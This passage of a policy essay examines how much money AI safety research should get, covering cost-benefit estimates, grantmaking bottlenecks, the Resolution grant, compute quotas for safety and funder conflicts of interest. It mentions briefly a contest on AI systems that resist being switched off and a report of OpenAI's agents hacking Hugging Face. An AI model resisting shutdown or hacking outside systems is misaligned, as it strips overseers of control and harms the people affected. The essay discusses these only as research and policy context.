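| Cut in each American's risk of death (5/9 of 0.1 points) | 0.055 points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
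| Value at $7 million per life, the lowest official figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

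The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement, like Jones's figure for effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. That seems reasonable for the package as a whole, which includes vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens. Most of the money would go to disease surveillance and other biological defences.

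AI safety and governance account for no more than $10 billion of the programme's cost, or $1 billion a year. At the same conservative values, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one in 65,000. Grants and public budgets worldwide already provide close to that annual amount. Shulman and Thornley were estimating what a reasonable programme might cost, not the most that would be worth spending, so their figure does not show that current funding is enough. But one can accept their argument without concluding that AI safety needs a hundred times more money.

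### Comparing the results with actual spending

Jones has said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, and in slides from August 2025, Jones called a third of that, about $100 billion, straightforward to justify. Outside funders will pay for about $0.7 billion of technical safety research in 2026, and Anthropic's safety compute may be worth another $0.9 billion. One percent of GDP is almost 200 times that $1.6 billion total.

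The two amounts measure different things. Jones counts all mitigation spending, which includes computer security, monitoring, inspections, vaccine stockpiles and the income companies lose when they delay a model. Research is only one part, and nobody has established how large that part should be. In the Covid-19 comparison, the 4% of GDP was lost output, not a research budget.

The next table shows how much the conclusion depends on research's share. The first budget is the cautious case spread over ten years.

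| Research's share of mitigation | Research budget if mitigation is $34 billion a year | Research budget if mitigation is $310 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.3 billion (a fifth of current spending) | $3 billion (2 times) |
| 10% | $3.4 billion (2 times) | $31 billion (19 times) |
| 50% | $17 billion (11 times) | $155 billion (97 times) |

A hundredfold gap in mitigation therefore does not imply a hundredfold gap in research. Even the size of the mitigation gap is uncertain, because nobody has added up what companies and governments already spend on monitoring, security and delays. Jones's figures also cover only the United States, while the $1.6 billion includes money from other countries and leaves out several large developers.

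At the larger budgets, research is also unlikely to be the main expense. Discussing Jones's paper in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed out that most proposals for reducing extreme risks would also affect how fast companies develop AI. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so mitigation on the same scale would probably consist largely of slower development.

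### Guessed probabilities

Many researchers distrust the surveys behind these calculations. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the 2023 survey as part of a movement that critics accuse of distracting from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Lashkari quotes, complained that many of the survey's questions assumed the existential-risk perspective. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are.

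The usual reply is that spending nothing also assumes a probability, one close to zero. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it doesn't make the guesses precise. With its costs counted in full, Jones's model gives spending levels from zero to 15.8% of GDP for risks between 1% and 10%, and some serious researchers put the risk well outside that range.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single number. A government could prepare one budget for a risk of 0.1% and another for 5%, and decide in advance which observable events would make it switch from the first to the second. The report gives the example of AI automating more than half of AI research.

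Lashkari also raises the possibility that people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. A cautious planner would then use the worst plausible probability and spend more than the average estimate suggests.

### Small risks, large risks and extinction

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around one in 10,000. Suppose workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 risk of death each year. Ten thousand of them would together receive $10 million, and one would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. None of them has agreed to die for that sum, and the figure becomes unreliable as the risk grows. Applied to a 20% risk, it implies that removing the risk would be worth $2 million to each person, which most people could never pay.

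The model partly accounts for this, because each further dollar people give up hurts them more as they become poorer. The objection also matters less for the decisions funders face. An extra $1 billion would change the risk by a tiny amount, and the $10 million figure measures small changes in risk. The figure is much weaker support for a claim about 15.8% of GDP.

A harder question is whether extinction is as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths. Counting even one future generation nearly doubles Jones's published baseline. But Chevalier (2025) suggests in *Existential AI risk* that the public may see extinction as less bad than that sum, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

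Chevalier also asks who would pay. A safer world protects every country, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States would be $646 billion, too little to justify funding the measure alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and all gain.

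### Other priorities

People who think extinction very unlikely can accept the whole method and still reach a different answer. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% applies to the rest of this century, the risk is about 0.05% per decade. Jones's test then gives about 0.15, far below the 1 needed to justify any spending, even before correcting the costs. If the risk is 0.01%, as LeCun estimates, $1 billion of research would have to remove about 0.3% of it to break even, a hundred times the proportion needed when the risk is 1%.

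Others consider present harms more urgent. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing about AI worried them most, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

These answers do not contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, which safety research in the narrow sense also covers. Only about one in 19 of the people invited completed the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

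Cost-benefit analysis is easier for a funder who prioritizes present harms, because fraud, wrong diagnoses and security breaches happen often enough for researchers to count them and see whether a measure reduces them. Such a funder would probably spend more on testing and security for systems already in use, and less on controlling AI that does not yet exist. Some projects serve both aims, such as research on stopping chatbots from helping criminals.

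### How governments pay for protection from other dangers

Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because it also protects the whole planet from a small chance of extinction. By Chevalier's rough calculation, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on it since 2015. That paid for a mission in 2022 that successfully changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier guesses that the programme halved the risk of a strike that would devastate the country, which had been about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, the reduction is 1.2 in 100,000:

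*$3 billion ÷ (340 million people × 0.000012) ≈ $0.75 million per life*

The asteroid figure is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for a life ten years from now. With that figure, the value that determines whether to spend anything on AI risk would fall from 3 to 0.3, and the model's baseline result would be zero spending.

A government may spend more or less than it should. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, so Congress may be spending too little on it. Asteroids also differ from AI in ways that affect the cost of protection. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, engineers know how to deflect it, and no company profits from making an impact more likely.

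A comparison with climate change suggests the opposite. Lashkari estimates that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing climate change, about what Jones recommends for AI. But scientists can predict the damage from a warmer climate far better than the damage from AI, and much of the equipment that prevents warming also produces useful things such as electricity.

Safety's share of costs is hard to isolate in nuclear power, aviation and drug development, though these may seem closer models because regulators in all three can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe enough. A reactor needs its cooling system both to prevent a meltdown and to generate power. Airline maintenance prevents delays as well as crashes, and clinical trials test whether a drug works as well as whether it harms patients.

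Much of the safety spending in each of these industries goes on inspections, equipment and compliance, so safety's share of total costs would be a poor target for spending on AI safety research. All three also have long records of past failures to learn from. Investigators can examine a crashed aircraft and change the design of the next one, but nobody would survive to investigate the disaster in Jones's calculation.

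## Choosing where additional money should go

A funder with money to add needs to know what the next dollar would achieve, which can differ greatly from what the average dollar has achieved. Funders usually pick the best projects in an area first, so later money tends to achieve less.

The table gives invented figures for two areas. Each number is the reduction in risk, on an arbitrary scale, from a further $10 million.

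| Further $10 million | Alignment research | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 |
| Second | 60 | 30 |
| Third | 35 | 22 |
| Fourth | 20 | 16 |
| Fifth | 12 | 11 |
| Sixth | 7 | 8 |

Suppose alignment research already has $30 million and protecting model weights has $10 million. Alignment has gained an average of 65 points per $10 million, against 40 for weights. A funder who went by these averages would give a new $30 million to alignment and gain 20 + 12 + 7 = 39 points. Giving $20 million to weights and $10 million to alignment would gain 30 + 22 + 20 = 72. Alignment shouldn't get all the new money, though it still ends up with the larger budget, $40 million against $30 million, because it is the more important area.

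The general rule is to give each new sum to the area where it does the most good, until the next dollar would do equal good everywhere. No funder has a table showing how much good the next dollar would do in each area, but funders can look for what makes returns fall. A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can use well before people, compute or good projects run short.

### What limits useful spending

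Experienced researchers may be the scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, says the shortage of experienced people for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, equal to 7–13% of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025. If it hired 60 people, 45 of them from other safety groups, the field would gain only 15 researchers, though the other 45 might do better work together. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so someone else will have to pay to train them.

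Grantmakers are also in short supply. Coefficient Giving says staff time is what most limits its work. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. FAR.AI received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to make its own grants, but the *FAR.AI Grant Program* considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated, because of "limited evaluation capacity".

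This shortage favours large grants. If each grant took 20 hours to investigate, giving away $160 million in grants of $200,000 would take 16,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's work. A single grant of $160 million would need far more than 20 hours, but not 800 times as many. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Small groups can lose out even if they would achieve more per dollar, in which case another grantmaker's salary might be the best use of the next $300,000.

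Money alone can't buy access to the strongest models. Resolution expects developers to keep some of them from general release for long periods and to refuse access to outsiders with weak security. Developers may not always make these decisions alone. Good security is cheaper per person in a large organisation. Security that costs $5 million a year would cost $1 million per researcher in a group of five, but $62,500 in a group of 80.

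A shortage of compute is the easiest of these limits to remove with money, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider larger compute budgets. Extra compute is less useful without people to design experiments, although that could change if AI systems take over more of the research.

The last limit is whether anyone can tell if a project has succeeded. A funder can confirm that a team has verified an operating system kernel, but not that a theory of alignment has made catastrophe less likely. Researchers in a field that cannot check its results can spend almost any amount of money, and they may achieve nothing for years before anyone notices.

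### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute; members of that institute's alignment team; and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution says $108 million of the grant is unconditional and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for compute. Coefficient Giving made the decision six weeks after the first conversation.

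Resolution describes most alignment work at the AI companies as reactive. It aims to understand, before anyone trains a superhuman system, why a system that behaves well in tests should also behave well in situations that nobody can test. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, Irving predicted a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If that is right, evidence from today's models may not apply to those later models.

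Resolution is mainly trying to understand scientifically how neural networks learn, and to prove that a training method would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a less capable judge can choose between them. Because Resolution does not expect to prove this for real neural networks, it will make assumptions about training and then try to bring practice closer to them. The guarantee will therefore again depend on φ.

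The two routes can support each other. A proof might show that debate is safe at equilibrium, where no debater could do better by changing its strategy. The proof would be useless if training never reached the equilibrium, and research on how networks learn could help show whether it does. Resolution gives this as one reason to put both kinds of researcher in the same organisation.

Resolution is also betting that AI can do much of the work. AI agents would help write proofs and run experiments while people decide which problems matter. Resolution thinks theory suits automation because even a partial proof can expose a bad idea faster than hundreds of experiments. It acknowledges that current models lack the judgement of the best researchers, that some of their mistakes will be very hard to catch, and that automation may not work in time.

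Resolution says that all of the bets could fail, and that finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard would also count as progress. That is reasonable in science, but it makes the grant difficult to judge, because a working method and strong evidence that the method can't work would both be successes. The funder could agree on more specific signs in advance. One encouraging sign would be a theory that correctly predicted how a model behaves in situations the researchers had not yet examined. Another would be a developer changing its training because of a result, though this is a demanding test, since Resolution notes that no existing theory non-profit has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. It would be discouraging if the assumptions in the theorems never came closer to real training, or if checking the AI's work took longer than doing the work by hand.

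The $52 million comes with conditions about hiring and compute. If Resolution can't find enough good people, Coefficient Giving can keep up to a third of the money for something else. But Resolution could be fully staffed and meet these conditions without producing useful results. Hiring has started well, since a team working on the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents has joined. That team expects to disagree at times with the rest of the organisation about priorities.

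Resolution's cost per person is high. If the $108 million lasted three years and supported an average of 40 people, it would come to $900,000 per person per year, including compute. A funder should compare funding Resolution with funding several smaller groups and with training new researchers.

### Spending now or waiting

Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to an organisation than money in two years, because hiring and planning take time. Faster AI progress strengthens the argument. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

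According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it in the next year.

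Suppose the world would have had six years to prepare for a dangerous kind of AI at the old pace, but has only three because the pace has doubled. A new organisation that needs one year to hire and two more to produce results would finish just in time if it were funded today, and a year late if it were funded next year.

The estimate isn't conclusive, because it covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. When METR included models from other developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The six years would then become 4.3, and the new organisation could wait a year and still finish in time.

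Waiting has advantages too. If AI is speeding up capability research, it may also make safety research cheaper, so that $10 million in two years buys as much as $20 million now. Funders would know more by then, such as whether Resolution's approach had produced anything. Spending quickly can also push up salaries without adding researchers.

However, money saved for later is useful only if it arrives before the danger does. It will also buy less if many other donors have already funded the best projects, and both Coefficient Giving and Resolution think a large increase in philanthropy may be coming. A reserve would be most valuable if that increase never came, for example after the crash in AI companies' value that Chen asks about.

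A funder can spend on different things at different times. Training researchers, founding organisations and negotiating access to models take a long time, so they should start early. Experiments that AI agents could soon run more cheaply can wait. Coefficient Giving hedges in a similar way, with one team planning for transformative AI within a few years and others working across a range of possible dates. It is also looking for founders through *Project Tailwind*, a call for ambitious new safety initiatives.

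### Grants, prizes, public laboratories and rules

The best way to pay depends on what the funder knows in advance.

| Method | What the funder must know first | Who pays if the research fails | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Which people are likely to do good work | The funder | Open-ended research |
| Prize | What a correct answer looks like | Everyone who enters and doesn't win | Well-defined problems |
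| Public laboratory | Which skills the state will need for years | Taxpayers | Testing and sensitive research |
| Rule for companies | What companies should do and how to check it | Companies and their customers | Work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute |

Grants are flexible but can end abruptly. UK AISI's Alignment Project offered up to £1 million per project, and the institute announced the first 60 awards. It then warned in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants. A university group that hired people with an award may have to find another funder to keep them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, also runs a fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients, an average of roughly $450,000 each.

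Prizes are rare in AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for a contest on the shutdown problem, which included designing AI systems that do not resist being switched off. Prizes would suit the precise conjectures that some alignment research now produces, because a computer can check a proof, while judges may struggle to agree on which idea is best. But prizes shift costs to the entrants. If 50 teams each spent $100,000 competing for $1 million, they would spend $5 million in total, and teams without savings would stay away.

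A public laboratory can build expertise without raising money from companies or donors, but it has to compete for staff. The UK institute lost Irving and several alignment researchers to Resolution, which pays much more than universities and non-profits usually do. Giving more money to a rival employer can therefore weaken a public laboratory, and a government that wants to keep its laboratory strong may have to raise salaries before adding projects.

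Rules can raise far more than any of these, because the companies control most of the compute.

### Minimum shares of compute

The White House commitments described earlier set no minimum for safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes one. The group was responding to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked for ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

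The proposal would require each developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits.

Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the figures and could exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals how a model is built.

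The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies wasted all of it on capability work. The government would raise it towards 25% once the system was producing useful research. Anthropic's estimate of 6% covered only its research and development compute. If half of its compute is for research, as assumed earlier, safety gets about 3% of the total, so even the starting minimum would require an increase. With total compute costs of about $29 billion in 2026, 5% would be $1.5 billion and 25% about $7.3 billion. The larger sum is more than ten times what outside funders provide for technical safety research, and the same shortage of people would make it hard to spend well.

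A company that has to publish its experiments may avoid using its best methods in them, which would make the results less relevant to its strongest models. Companies could also get around the customer minimum by training on data that customers generate, so the proposal bans such training. A fixed share slows progress most in the early stages, but AI Futures Project would prefer the extra time later, when the risks are greater and AI could help more with safety research.

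Another objection is that American limits would let China catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On that estimate, the United States could slow down temporarily, but it would need an international agreement to slow down indefinitely.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

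Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in November 2026 to compare two sources of extra compute for safety, which were compute that serves customers and compute that develops stronger models. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research ends and frees its compute.

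The scenario begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends 18 months later, when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, one developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumes that:

- The chance of a permanent loss of human control during the 18 months is 75%.
- The total supply of compute doubles every six months.
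- The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share delays the end by only 4.1 months.
- Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half also rises with a square root. Doubling the safety share therefore increases learning by about a fifth.
- Safety knowledge reduces every later danger in the same proportion.

A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but it can't make customers lose more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in the 18 months, or delay any advance by more than a year.

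Whether compute for safety should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on how much of the compute freed at the end customers could use. If they could then use more than 63.5% of all compute, delay would deprive them of a lot of service, so the compute for safety should come from them. Below 63.5%, capability research should contribute too. For each unit of service that customers lose, taking compute from them cuts the total danger by 0.084. Taking it from capability research cuts the danger by 0.062 if customers could use all the freed compute, but by 0.111 if they could use none of it.

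| Rule | Share for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute at a constant rate | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up compute mostly at the start | Over a third at first, later 5% | 51.0% |
| As above, but capability research also contributes | Varies | 50.1% at best |

Spending early helps because knowledge gained at the start provides protection in every later period, and because customers lose less while models are weaker. Taking resources from capability research as well makes little difference at this level of sacrifice.

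Gan calls the results a conditional scenario, and the arithmetic shows why they are not forecasts. The chance of catastrophe *P* depends on the total danger *H* that builds up over the period:

*P = 1 − e^(−H)*

At 75%, *H* is 1.39, and at 51% it is 0.71, so the best customer-funded rule roughly halves *H*. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the same halving would lower it to 14%. The 75% comes from AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and called it highly uncertain. Gan also chose the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that a careful approach could lower the risk to 40%, so the model isn't evidence that safety research works that well.

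Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months are over. In one test where the danger continued, the constant customer-funded rule left a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model has only one developer, which obeys the regulator and has no profit motive, so it leaves out the races between developers described earlier.

The 63.5% threshold also depends heavily on other assumptions. It rises to 240% if the value of each extra unit of service declines faster, which means that capability research should contribute in every case. It falls to 43% if that value declines more slowly. The threshold also rises above 100% if the regulator is allowed to take about a third of the value of customers' services instead of 11.5%.

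Gan's model also favours taking compute from research whenever research already uses more than 64% of the total, regardless of how much customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. An auditor would need to separate those uses before applying the rule.

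### Can researchers criticise the people who pay them?

Many of the people who pay for safety research have a financial interest in what it finds. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company and pays $10 million for a study of the company's models. If bad results would lower the share price by 5%, the donor stands to lose $50 million, five times the cost of the study. A donor who plans to give the shares away still has this interest, because a lower price would leave less to give.

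By default, Coefficient Giving donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes the motive of private profit, but the charity's income still depends on how well those companies do. Stan points to a similar tension at Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood depends on Coefficient Giving, which expects much of the next wave of philanthropic money to come from the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

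Companies also pay for outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, on the grounds that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. Sending the money through a coalition that includes a government institute gives researchers more distance from the company than a direct grant would.

METR offers the best evidence on how such dependence works in practice. It took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR has also received access and free usage credits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator can't do this work without access, so access can influence it as much as money can.

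Even so, METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the company's models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

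The more serious concern is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and said that this evidence could help other developers to move faster. METR could disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement of that evidence. This may be an acceptable condition of access if the secrets really are dangerous, though a company would give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. A second evaluator, chosen and paid by a government, could inspect the same evidence and report whether it agreed.

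Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak more freely if it found only obstacles. It also believes that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. But it is starting with a single funder and will need the companies' permission to use their strongest unreleased models, so it isn't fully independent either.

These conflicts affect some projects much more than others. Anyone can check a proof about a training method, so its validity doesn't depend on who pays for it, but an accident investigation or a judgement that a model is too dangerous to release depends far more on trust. Donors with no stake in AI companies are scarce, and their money will do the most good by supporting work that depends on trust, through grants that last several years and guarantee the right to publish.
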